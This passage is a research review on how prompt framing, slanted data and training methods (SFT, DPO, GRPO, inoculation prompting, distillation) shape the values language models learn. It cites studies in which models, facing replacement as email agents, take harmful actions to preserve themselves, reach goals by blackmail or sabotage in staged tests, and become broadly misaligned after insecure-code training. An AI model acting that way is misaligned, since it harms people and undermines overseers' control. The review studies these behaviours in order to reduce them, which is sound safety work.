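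Across nine models and about 105,000 predictions, the average score was 0.30. Every model scored below 0.5, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Forty examples of the user's choices worked no better than a few, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Scores varied more by value, with tradition at 0.51 and universalism at 0.42.

Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the models often focused on the superficial traits in their reasoning. The models could accurately match options to values when the researchers named the values, so the difficulty seems to be working out which value explains a series of choices.

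A low score isn't exactly a mistake, because the value and the trait predicted the user's earlier choices equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues deliberately made the two overlap perfectly to create a worst case. In a real prompt set, some informal users would oppose the discount. Some of the traits, such as whether a tool adapts to its user or always behaves the same way, have little to do with wording.

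The larger limitation is that the models read the example choices within a single prompt and weren't trained on them, so their weights didn't change. The researchers call this a proxy for training and leave training itself for future work. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The result is a reason to suspect that a model will pick up a style if the style and a value always appear together in its training data, but it isn't evidence that finetuning does this.

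Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a small result from removing training examples that used either of two overused openings, which the team had found with a pattern scan. Removing the examples that opened by validating the user's feelings reduced such openings from 26% to 20% of the trained model's responses. Removing those that opened by accepting or rejecting the user's premise reduced such openings from 52% to 41%. Neither change made much difference to how often the model confirmed a user's delusions, so the model had learned the style of its examples without an obvious effect on the behaviour the team cared about. However, these patterns were in the responses rather than the prompts, and the experiment deleted examples instead of rewording them.

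### The same conversations after different reading

The cheese experiment by Li and colleagues reversed the approach of Nie and colleagues. It kept the finetuning conversations fixed and changed the documents the model was trained on beforehand. A preference for cream cheese over Brie, for example, could come from thrift, a liking for American food, or taste alone. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed such preferences to thrift, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American food.

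The documents explained the reason at length. The examples that Li and colleagues have published for the pro-American copy run from about 2,400 to 21,400 characters. They include an invented survey of Llama's food preferences and a review of a Californian Monterey Jack, supposedly written by Llama. The copies were trained on these documents before any training as a chat assistant, and were taught only later that they were Llama, as Li and colleagues said in a reply to a reader.

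The cheese conversations contributed too. Copies trained on the documents and then on general chat data, but not on those conversations, showed weaker preferences on the new subjects, averaged over four training runs per condition.

The researchers call this method model spec midtraining, and they also tested it on a more serious problem, in which a model acting as a company's email agent discovers it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and the finetuning conversations were simple exchanges with a user. Training on both reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training without the documents, on conversations that included written-out reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With enough of those conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without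 the documents as with them.

All of this evidence concerns content, because the documents supplied reasons that the conversations lacked. In one comparison that kept the amount of text equal, the researchers lengthened a five-rule specification either by explaining the values behind each rule or by adding more detailed rules. Both versions reduced harmful behaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules.

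The cheese result still matters for framing because a prompt can also supply a reason. "Cream cheese" could answer both "Brie is beyond my budget. What should I put on the crackers?" and "I'm hosting a Fourth of July picnic. What should I put on the crackers?" Thousands of examples like the first might teach a model thrift, and thousands like the second might teach it a taste for American things. In the pricing case, responses that uphold rural discounts could teach equity, a preference for low prices or a habit of siding with customers against companies, depending on which reasons recur in the prompts. No experiment has yet tested whether a sentence in a prompt can have the same effect as a long document.

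Researchers have found different results on how long the effects of such documents last. Kutasov and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents about its constitution and found that the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misbehaving AI made a different model less aligned in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning and didn't carry over to more realistic tests. Google DeepMind eventually found improvements on most of its tests, after weeks without a positive result. Its early models could list the traits described in the documents but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

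### Documents or conversations

Training text can also be reworded by turning a document into a conversation with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write a user question for each document, so that a lightly rephrased version of the document became the answer. Models trained on the original documents recalled facts about the constitution better than models trained on the conversations, and made up less about it. This held whether the documents described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, what Claude tends to be like or what Claude prefers. The documents were only slightly better on open-ended questions, which come closer to measuring behaviour, so the format seems to have affected what the models knew more than how they answered.

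*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tried to make a similar comparison with texts that encourage compassion for animals, but the amount of training differed even though the content was similar. One model trained on documents with 5.12 million relevant tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other trained on questions and answers with only about 190,000, because its training counted only the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. An advantage for the documents could come from having 27 times as much text to learn from.

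### Who faces the dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues also compared two kinds of training prompt in their work on Claude Sonnet 4. One training set resembled their staged tests, in which the AI itself can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. In the other, called "difficult advice", a user asks for help with their own dilemma, in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. The response gives thoughtful advice in line with the constitution.

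Training on 85 million tokens of the best responses to situations like those in the tests reduced misconduct to about 1%. Training on difficult advice achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated check of its behaviour.

The two sets of prompts differ in more than point of view, so comparing them doesn't show that an adviser's point of view teaches values better than an actor's. The advice prompts cover different situations, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Their responses also went through the rewriting step. Without that step, most of the improvement disappeared, so putting the user in the dilemma did little unless the responses were also good.

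A fair test of framing would present the same situation from two points of view. In one version, a user writes, "My manager wants me to hide a surcharge on the rural bills. What should I do?" In the other, the model runs the billing system and the manager tells it to hide the surcharge. Both responses would give the same reasons at the same length, but their wording would have to differ because the first advises the user not to hide the surcharge and the second refuses to hide it.

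In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement-learning prompts that contained harmful requests and changed only the text around those requests, adding descriptions of tools the model didn't need and varying the system prompts. Training on a mix that included these versions reduced misconduct in the dilemma tests slightly but significantly faster than training on the original prompts alone. But some of the new system prompts also described circumstances in which the harmful request might be acceptable, which changes what the model has to decide.

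## When a leading prompt keeps its slant from being learned

Training a model on a slanted response may barely change its usual behaviour if the prompt already makes that response the obvious one. A surplus of prompts leading toward one side could therefore shift the model less than the imbalance in the data suggests, or even shift it in the opposite direction.

### Why an expected answer teaches little

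SFT reduces a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example response. To see what this does to a slant, reduce the pricing responses to one choice, for or against a rural discount. Let p be the probability that the model in training already recommends the discount after a certain kind of prompt, and let q be the share of training responses to such prompts that recommend it. The average push toward the discount, measured on the model's log-odds, is proportional to

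**q − p**

Suppose every training response recommends the discount, so q is 1. If the model already recommends it half the time after a neutral question, the push is 0.5. After "How do we fix prices that shut poor rural families out?" the model might already recommend the discount 95% of the time, so the push is only 0.05. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a weaker push has less effect on its answers to other questions. If only 80% of the training responses to the leading prompt recommend the discount, the push is −0.15, and training makes the model less likely to recommend the discount even though most of the examples favour it.

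Whether the model being trained learns the slant depends on how it reacts to the prompt, but a different model may have written the responses. A developer therefore needs to run the matched-framing test on both models.

With DPO, by contrast, the first push on the log-odds in the same two-way choice has a fixed size, however likely the prompt already makes the chosen response. This argument therefore gives no reason to expect leading prompts to protect a model trained with DPO. The main experiments below all used SFT.

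### Asking for the unwanted trait

In October 2025, two groups published work on the same idea, which they called inoculation prompting. They trained models on prompts with added text that asked for an unwanted trait in the responses, then tested the models without that text.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, took maths questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these normally learns both habits. When the researchers added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" during training, GPT-4.1 almost never spoke Spanish in later tests but still often wrote in capitals. When the prompt instead told it to capitalise, it almost never wrote in capitals but still often spoke Spanish.

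They repeated this with the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. After training with the Spanish instruction, 75% of its test answers were in capitalised English, which appeared nowhere in the training data. After training with the capitals instruction, 96% were in uncapitalised Spanish. After training with neither instruction, the figures were 2% and 0%. The test prompt asked for concise answers. Without that request, the 75% fell to 35% and the 96% rose to 100%.

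A second experiment more closely resembles a prompt set with mixed framings. Half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and ordinary training produced a model that used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training on the trait changes the model's general behavior less. To test this, they first taught Qwen2.5 7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers under the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, so that German was surprising under the Alice prompt, the same training made it answer in German as Bob too. A similar test with capital letters worked less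 well.

Most leading prompts don't instruct the model to do anything, but Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that statements can also keep a model from learning a bias in its training data. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score. A prompt stating that such reviews have higher scores was better at keeping the model from learning this pattern than a prompt telling it to give them higher scores. Presuppositions also present a claim as fact, so they may have the same effect.

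They also trained Gemma 2B on 1,000 examples in which a user proposes a correct answer to a maths problem and the response praises the user and agrees. Because the user was always right, the model learned to agree with wrong answers as well. Most prompts that said the user was correct, or told the model to behave as if the user were correct, reduced this agreement with wrong answers. Changing "behave as if" to "respond as if" made one of them much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced later praise, but mostly didn't stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers. A prompt apparently protects only against learning the part of the response that it makes more likely.

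A model that stops adopting a user's view does not necessarily learn to question it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested the technique on a version of the same maths task designed to rule out shortcuts, and found that it rarely led models to correct the user's false claim.

Wichers and colleagues describe the effect with a formula:

**change on neutral prompts = k × (trait level in the responses − level the training prompt already draws out)**

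Here k is the share of the change that carries over from the training prompts to neutral ones. In 32 combinations of traits, prompts and data with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1, and a little lower for large effects. In one case, the training prompt drew out more of a trait than the training responses contained, and the model showed less of that trait after training than before.

The formula is only approximate. In four of five settings, prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also did more to keep the model from learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the untrained model ignored the instructions, so there was nothing to compare. Prompts can also suppress more than the developer intends. Asking for playful responses also makes them more empathetic, and training with that request kept the model from learning empathy the researchers wanted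 it to learn. Prompts that lead toward equity might interfere with teaching compassion in the same way.

### Insecure code for a class

An earlier experiment produced a similar effect with ordinary user messages. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. As a control, they kept the same insecure responses but had the users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The requests varied in wording, much as a generator's prompts do. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

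Betley and colleagues suggested that the request gives the code an innocent explanation. Another possibility, based on the training loss, is that the request makes the code expected, whatever the motive. Tan and colleagues' results support the second view, because the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also prevented most emergent misalignment, though it hardly supplies an innocent motive. A commenter who had apparently worked on *Inoculation prompting* likewise wrote, in a discussion of the paper, that the technique works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data.

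Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the classroom version still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the request. A leading prompt might similarly keep a model from favouring equity in general but leave it with a habit of recommending rural discounts.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested the classroom models in *Conditional misalignment*. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers wrapped the same questions in text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. A version trained on secure code stayed near zero in both tests, so the classroom wording alone didn't cause the misaligned answers. For GPT-4o, the rate with the wrapper was 0.3%. At least in GPT-4.1, then, the model had learned some misalignment, but it showed only when a prompt resembled the training data.

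### Window shifting

Responses can also contain less of a trait than the prompt asks for. Experiments on "window shifting" covered both cases by varying a prefix, a short instruction placed before the request. The researchers varied it at three stages: when one model wrote the training responses, when another model learned from them, and when they tested the trained model. The trait was answer length, and the prefixes ranged from "Respond briefly" to requests for the most detailed response possible. Most runs trained GPT-4.1 on 500 examples.

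Training on the same responses made the model's answers shorter when the prefix asked for longer answers than the data contained, and generally made them longer when the prefix asked for shorter ones. When the training responses were a quarter as long as the prefix would normally produce, the trained model's answers became about half as long on average. The effect was strongest when the test prefix matched the training prefix and shrank as the two prefixes became less similar. Four other models showed a similar pattern, though less clearly in the two open ones.

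One drawback was that a mismatch between prefix and response also taught the model to respond less to requests about length. The standard deviation of answer lengths across the test prefixes was 0.89 of the mean when the researchers trained on fairly short answers without a prefix, but 0.29 when they trained on the same answers with prefixes asking for very long ones. If values work the same way, training on balanced answers to one-sided prompts could make a model less sensitive to framing, but also less likely to write a one-sided speech when a user wants one.

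In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 100 honest solutions to programming problems, with prompts that encouraged or discouraged cheating on the tests. The prompts had very different effects on the original model, but the trained models all behaved much alike. This experiment, which came closer than the first to testing a value, showed no window shifting.

### Could any fixed phrase do the same?

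Some of these results have a simpler explanation. A model trained with the same phrase in every example may show what it learned only when that phrase is present, even if the phrase is unrelated to the behaviour. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Researchers test inoculated models without the phrase used in training, but often give comparison models the same system prompt in training and testing. They can therefore mistake an effect of the phrase's presence for an effect of its meaning.

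Riché and Warncke repeated or extended seven inoculation experiments. Irrelevant prompts, such as an unrelated fact or an invented persona, weakened at least one trait in five of them, but neither trait in the Spanish and capitals experiment. Inoculation prompts often weakened the trait the researchers wanted to keep as well as the one they wanted to remove. Replacing the single inoculation prompt with many rephrasings usually restored much of the wanted trait, but in most cases it also restored some of the unwanted one. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences may be noise.

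Conditionalization can't be the whole explanation, because it would weaken Spanish and capitals alike, whereas Tan and colleagues could choose which of the two the model learned. They also found that a placebo, a system prompt much like one that worked but with no mention of flawed code, did not prevent emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" did much worse than relevant ones.

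*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports the same for three 6.9-billion-parameter models. A strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the trait did better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If the model had merely tied its misbehaviour to the prompt, the prompt should have brought all of it back. Riché and Warncke themselves think inoculation prompts that work well do so mainly through their meaning, but they could not determine how much conditionalization adds.

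Conditionalization could also affect the value the developer wants to teach. If nearly every generated prompt opens with "Hi there" and explains the user's situation in tidy paragraphs, a model may tie its concern for equity to such messages and show less of it to users who write differently. More varied prompts should reduce this problem but, going by the rephrasing results, would also let an unwanted slant spread more easily.

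### Three predictions for a values dataset

The formula from Wichers and colleagues also gives predictions for the earlier data-tilt example, in which half the prompts were favourable (mean lean +0.6) and a tenth hostile (−0.6). Suppose that favourable prompts already draw a lean of m from the model about to be trained, and hostile prompts a lean of −m. The predicted change on neutral questions is k × (0.6 − m) × (0.5 − 0.1). Dividing by the data tilt of +0.24 gives

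**transfer factor = k × (1 − m/0.6)**

The same prompts and responses can therefore have quite different effects:

| How the model reacts to slanted prompts before training | k | Transfer factor | Learned tilt on neutral questions | Where the slant appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (m = 0) | 1 | 1 | +0.24 | On all questions |
| Not at all (m = 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.02 | Almost only on leading questions |
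| As much as the responses do (m = 0.6) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Only on leading questions, as before training |
| More than the responses do (m = 0.9) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.12 | Opposite shift on neutral questions |

The second and third rows look alike on neutral questions, but in the second the model learns to follow leading prompts during training, while in the third it already did. Testing the model on leading questions before and after training would distinguish the two cases. All of this is inferred from a formula that its inventors tested on traits such as brevity and playfulness. No experiment has yet applied it to a values dataset.

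The prediction is more surprising when the developer is deliberately teaching equity. Suppose the untrained model leans +0.6 under favourable prompts, 0 under neutral ones and −0.6 under hostile ones, and the specification raises the leans of the training responses to +0.8, +0.5 and +0.4. The gaps are then 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, so the model learns most from hostile prompts. With k at 1, the balanced benchmark mix (a quarter favourable, half neutral, a quarter hostile) would move neutral answers 0.55 toward equity. The filtered mix would move them only 0.40, even though it has a data tilt of +0.09 toward equity.

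### Which data should lead to which result

A slant should spread to all questions when the model being trained can't link it to anything in the prompt. This could happen when a strong model writes responses that reflect subtle cues, such as which facts the user chose to mention, and a weaker model that misses those cues is trained on them. It should also happen when slanted responses follow neutral prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tested the second case in six setups, including one on sycophancy. Most training examples contained an unwanted trait and a prompt requesting it, while a small group of clean examples had neutral prompts. Putting unwanted responses into the neutral group made the trait appear much more often under prompts that didn't request it. Putting clean responses under the requesting prompt had little effect on how often it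 did. A few hundred slanted answers to neutral questions may therefore do more damage than the same number of slanted answers to leading ones.

Longer training may also make a model more likely to learn the slant as a general tendency. Wichers and colleagues saw signs in two settings that inoculation weakens with more training steps, perhaps because training overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt.

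A model is more likely to confine the slant to leading questions when those questions always share recognisable wording and when varied neutral prompts are paired with balanced answers. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method relies on this contrast. Only 5% of their distinct examples were clean, but they repeated these under many different neutral prompts until they made up a quarter of the training. The unwanted trait then leaked less than with ordinary inoculation, and the model kept more of the wanted one. Repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less.

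Training a model on responses it wrote itself may also help, because it already assigns them a higher probability. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with a prompt that asked for them. When the model was tested with the training prompt, about 12% of its answers to other questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and about 22% if Qwen3-32B had. In a repeat with other models, training on a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

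"Leading questions" may include wordings that were not in the training set. In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to answer as Adolf Hitler under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Telling it never to adopt unexpected characters also brought out the persona at substantial rates, though this varied greatly between training runs. With a different training prompt, only close paraphrases brought it out. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts varied in phrasing, but a cue that resembled them still raised misalignment from 0.21 to as much as 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state similar to the one the training prompts produced, and that similar wording is a weaker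 predictor. This evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. A slant learned from prompts that call rural prices unjust could therefore also appear when a user insists that the prices are fair.

An opposite shift requires responses milder than the model would normally give to the prompt. Values pipelines could easily produce these, because a constitution that calls for balance, or a rewriting step that removes exaggeration, will make the answers to loaded prompts milder. If users keep demanding that the company stop gouging rural families and the answers keep weighing both sides, the model could end up less favourable to equity on neutral questions. This prediction has the weakest support of the three. It rests on the answer-length experiments and one case from Wichers and colleagues, and no such effect appeared in the experiment on cheating.

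## How small imbalances grow in training and pass to other models

Suppose slanted prompts have tilted the responses, so that 60% of the answers about rural pricing favour a discount. The trained model might then favour the discount about 60% of the time, less often, or nearly always. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu and colleagues measured this for political and social opinions. They changed the mix of answers in the training data and kept the prompts the same, so their experiment tests how slanted responses affect the model, but not whether the framing of prompts slants the responses.

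### Eleven mixtures of two groups' answers

The researchers took multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans and compared two groups at a time: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept a question only if the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

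Training used half of the questions in each set, with 25 reworded versions of each question, which made 2,500 examples for the party set. Copies of that training set varied the share of Democratic answers from 100% down to 0%, in steps of 10 percentage points. Each of three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) was trained in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. When there was more than one stage, only the last used the uneven mix, and the earlier stages used a balanced one.

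The agreement score compares how often the model's answer matches each group's most common answer:

**agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)**

A score of 0.5 means no lean. Amplification is how much further the agreement score lies from 0.5 than the training mix does, on the same side. If p is the share of group 1's answers in the training set, then

**amplification = agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5**

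After SFT on 60% Democratic answers, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72, which is like matching the Democrats on 72 of 100 questions and the Republicans on the other 28. This is an amplification of 0.12 over the 0.60 in the data. Measured against a balanced benchmark, the tilt grew from 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 in the data to 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 in the model, a transfer factor of 2.2. Larger imbalances have less room to grow because the agreement score can't exceed 1. At 90% Democratic answers, the factor can't exceed 1.25.

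The table averages the published scores over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixes between 10% and 90%. On average, these mixes are 25 points from an even split. An amplification of 15.4 points therefore puts the model 40.4 points from it, a transfer factor of 1.6.

| Training path | Amplification, trained questions (points) | Transfer factor | Amplification, new questions (points) | Transfer factor |
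|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | 1.6 | −5.0 | 0.8 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | 1.7 | −6.6 | 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | 1.4 | −7.7 | 0.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | 1.2 | −10.3 | 0.6 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | 1.5 | −8.8 | 0.6 |

On questions covered in training, the imbalance grew in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and group pair. It still grew when the researchers mixed in five times as many exam questions as opinion questions, trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, or started from chat models.

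### New questions and reasoning

On questions that the training didn't cover, the shift was usually smaller than the imbalance in the data. Agreement changed as the share of one group's answers rose from 30% to 70%, but little beyond that range.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found much stronger transfer to new questions. They trained models toward one end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism over collectivism, using everyday decisions with two options, and excluded every question about work and family from the training. Early in the first pass through the data, models trained with SFT already chose the trained side on nearly all questions held back for testing. The preference also appeared when models answered in their own words, although the training was all multiple choice.

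All of their training answers favoured one side, which explains some of the difference. Their cultural questions were also more alike, because every one involved the same two perspectives, whereas the Pew questions cover politics, health, science and family life. A values-finetuning set that teaches equity across 100 domains is more like the cultural questions than the Pew questions, so the table's transfer factors for new questions may be too low for it.

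The one-sided training also made models worse at taking the opposite view when prompted to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. Training them only to recognise the two views restored much of this ability and left their usual preference mostly unchanged.

Liu and colleagues also trained models to reason before answering, using short chains of reasoning that GPT-5.4 had written to support each answer. On questions covered in training, these models' agreement roughly matched the training mix, a transfer factor near 1. On new questions, the shift was weaker than without reasoning. Training with reasoning therefore stopped the imbalance from growing, but the models still learned it.

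### How much of the growth comes from the scoring

The agreement score counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that learned a 60/40 mix perfectly, giving the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question, would score 1.0 and appear to have amplified the imbalance by 40 points.

Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities. Amplification was smaller on every path, with the largest drop for SFT, but it didn't disappear. This second score can exaggerate too, because it compares the model with the share of each group that chose each option, and on many questions the groups are close. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans chose an option, a model that gives it a probability of 60% also scores 1.0.

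Their measure of confidence is more informative here. It is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when the model is certain. After training on a balanced mix, it was below 0.25 for SFT and about 0.7 for SFT followed by DPO. On a question with two options, 0.7 means the model gives one of them a probability of about 95%. So DPO turned evenly divided examples into firm answers, while much of the amplification after SFT may come from the scoring. A chatbot normally samples its answers according to their probabilities, so users would see less of a tilt after SFT than the agreement score suggests.

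Dierking and colleagues explain why preference training can turn a slight majority into a strong default. Its optimum multiplies the odds that the model started with. For DPO with two possible answers, the rule is

**new odds = starting odds × (share preferring A / share preferring B)^(1/β)**

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Liu and colleagues used a β of 0.1, so the exponent is 10. If 60% of the comparisons prefer the Democratic answer, the ratio is 1.5, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. A model that began undecided would end up giving the Democratic answer a probability of 98%. A short training run need not get that far.

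### Removing a preference that a model already has

The formula also shows why balanced data may not correct a model. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and DPO leaves the model's odds unchanged. SFT instead moves the model toward the proportions in the new data, whatever its starting odds.

Liu and colleagues tested this on eleven Llama models whose Democratic agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 after SFT. A second round of SFT, with 40% to 60% Democratic answers, brought every model to an even balance. Balanced DPO data left the models close to where they had started. The model trained only on Republican answers became neutral when 70% of the DPO comparisons favoured the Democratic answer. The model trained only on Democratic answers crossed the midpoint when between 60% and 70% favoured the Republican answer. For a model that starts at odds of 99 to 1, the formula predicts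 that this crossing happens at 61%.

GRPO did worst with the model trained only on Republican answers, which kept its Republican preference even when GRPO rewarded only Democratic answers. If all eight answers GRPO samples for a question are Republican, they all get zero reward, which leaves no difference to learn from.

The researchers suggest that the same mechanism explains the small amplification when GRPO follows DPO. DPO makes the model confident, so its eight samples are usually alike and GRPO changes little. But training in this order also preserved existing preferences most strongly. No mix of answers in the final GRPO stage made the model neutral for four of the eleven starting points with Llama, five with Qwen and eight with OLMo. A developer who chose this order for its low amplification would also find an inherited preference harder to remove.

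A model can also look corrected while its earlier preference is easy to bring back. The researchers took Llama models trained in two stages and halved the second stage's change to the weights. Where the second stage had reversed the first preference, about half of the answers matching the new preference switched to the other group's answer (59% in one direction and 48% in the other). Where both stages favoured the same group, at most 1% switched.

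### When training sets a value

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of four Llama and Qwen models throughout training to see when their stances changed. Most of the change came early in SFT. On WildChat, for example, the smaller Llama model shifted 38 points toward neutral answers on immigration, and nearly all of that shift happened in the first 9% of training steps.

Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' values much less, and the researchers conclude that SFT mostly sets a model's values. But on climate change, PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 20 points, and SimPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point, raised it by 27.

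The researchers think the changes were generally small because the chosen and rejected responses in the data usually took similar stances. To test this, they built 9,453 prompts, each with one response that supported a position and one that opposed it. When training favoured the supportive responses, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15 and PPO left it unchanged. Weakening PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model allowed larger shifts. When training favoured the opposing responses, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, consistent with the finding that DPO retains existing preferences.

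Developers who use DPO to finetune values typically pick response pairs that differ clearly on the target value, so the large effects are the relevant ones. But these experiments kept the prompts fixed and changed only which response was labeled as better.

Models can pick up values from PPO as well as SFT, because a reward model scores their answers during PPO. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models trained on the same preference data, and traced value biases in their scores to the pretrained models they were built on. A developer could therefore balance the preference data and still get biased rewards.

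### Preferences that pass through unrelated answers

Liu and colleagues also tested distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. For each pair of groups and each training path, they chose two Llama teachers with opposite preferences. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a set of sentence puzzles, exam questions or maths problems, none of which asked for an opinion. Students from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families trained on those answers. The researchers then compared the agreement scores of students whose teachers had opposite preferences.

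| Model | Average gap, trained questions (points) | Average gap, new questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (teachers) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B (students) | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (students) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (students) | 1.5 | 1.0 |

"Trained questions" here are the ones the teachers trained on, since the students saw no opinion questions. The students moved toward their teachers' preferences, but their gaps were only 2% to 13% as large as the teachers'. Repeating the opinion training with other random seeds typically changed agreement scores by 1 to 8 points, so one pair of students could show a gap of this size by chance. Each average covers 45 pairs, so chance is less likely to explain the overall pattern.

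A less interesting explanation is that the students copied a habit of picking certain option numbers. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the effect in the opinion-trained models, so these models had partly learned which numbers to choose. On the sentence puzzles, two opposed teachers differed by up to 65 points in how often they answered "1". However, preferences also passed through the exam questions, which used letters, and the maths problems, which had written-out solutions.

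Researchers call this kind of transfer subliminal learning. In the standard demonstration, a teacher model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers sometimes comes to love cats too. Researchers disagree about what the effect requires. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, which Liu and colleagues used for their students. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer without LoRA, and between models with different architectures and pretraining data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but that it can also occur between different models if the questions cover a broad range of subjects.

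### When one model writes both prompts and responses

Some of the pipelines described at the start use one model to write both the prompts and the responses. That model's preferences could reach the trained model through the framing of the prompts, through openly slanted responses, or through responses unrelated to the value. An audit of the prompts can detect only slanted framing. Using a different model for only the prompts or only the responses would leave the original model's preferences in the other.

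In the distillation experiment, openly slanted responses moved the teachers by tens of points, while unrelated answers moved the students by only a few, which suggests that openly slanted responses matter most. No one appears to have tested whether model-written prompts can pass on a preference in the same hidden way. The questions in that experiment came from existing datasets, and the students trained only on the answers.

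A developer may also use each generation of a model to write data for the next. If the transfer factor stayed at 1.6, a tilt of 0.20 would reach 0.82 after three generations. At 0.8, it would fall to 0.10. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of runaway growth with SFT. The researchers gave models traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous copy's answers. The traits mostly stayed level or faded. With enough data, one trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. In one case, a trait grew when the researchers started with 24 examples of it but faded when they started with 26. When models wrote whole documents rather than answers, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

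The way answers are chosen could reconcile this result with the amplification that Liu and colleagues found after SFT. Training data sampled from a model pass on its probabilities, whereas the agreement score counts only its most probable answers, so growth that exists mainly in the score wouldn't build up over generations.

The DPO results were less reassuring, because traits grew reliably when each round continued from the previous model and training favored that model's recent answers over the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. In the question-and-answer experiments, the user prompts came from a fixed set about personal dilemmas. A loop in which each model also writes the next round's prompts could behave differently, because the framing could change from one generation to the next.

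### Effects on other values

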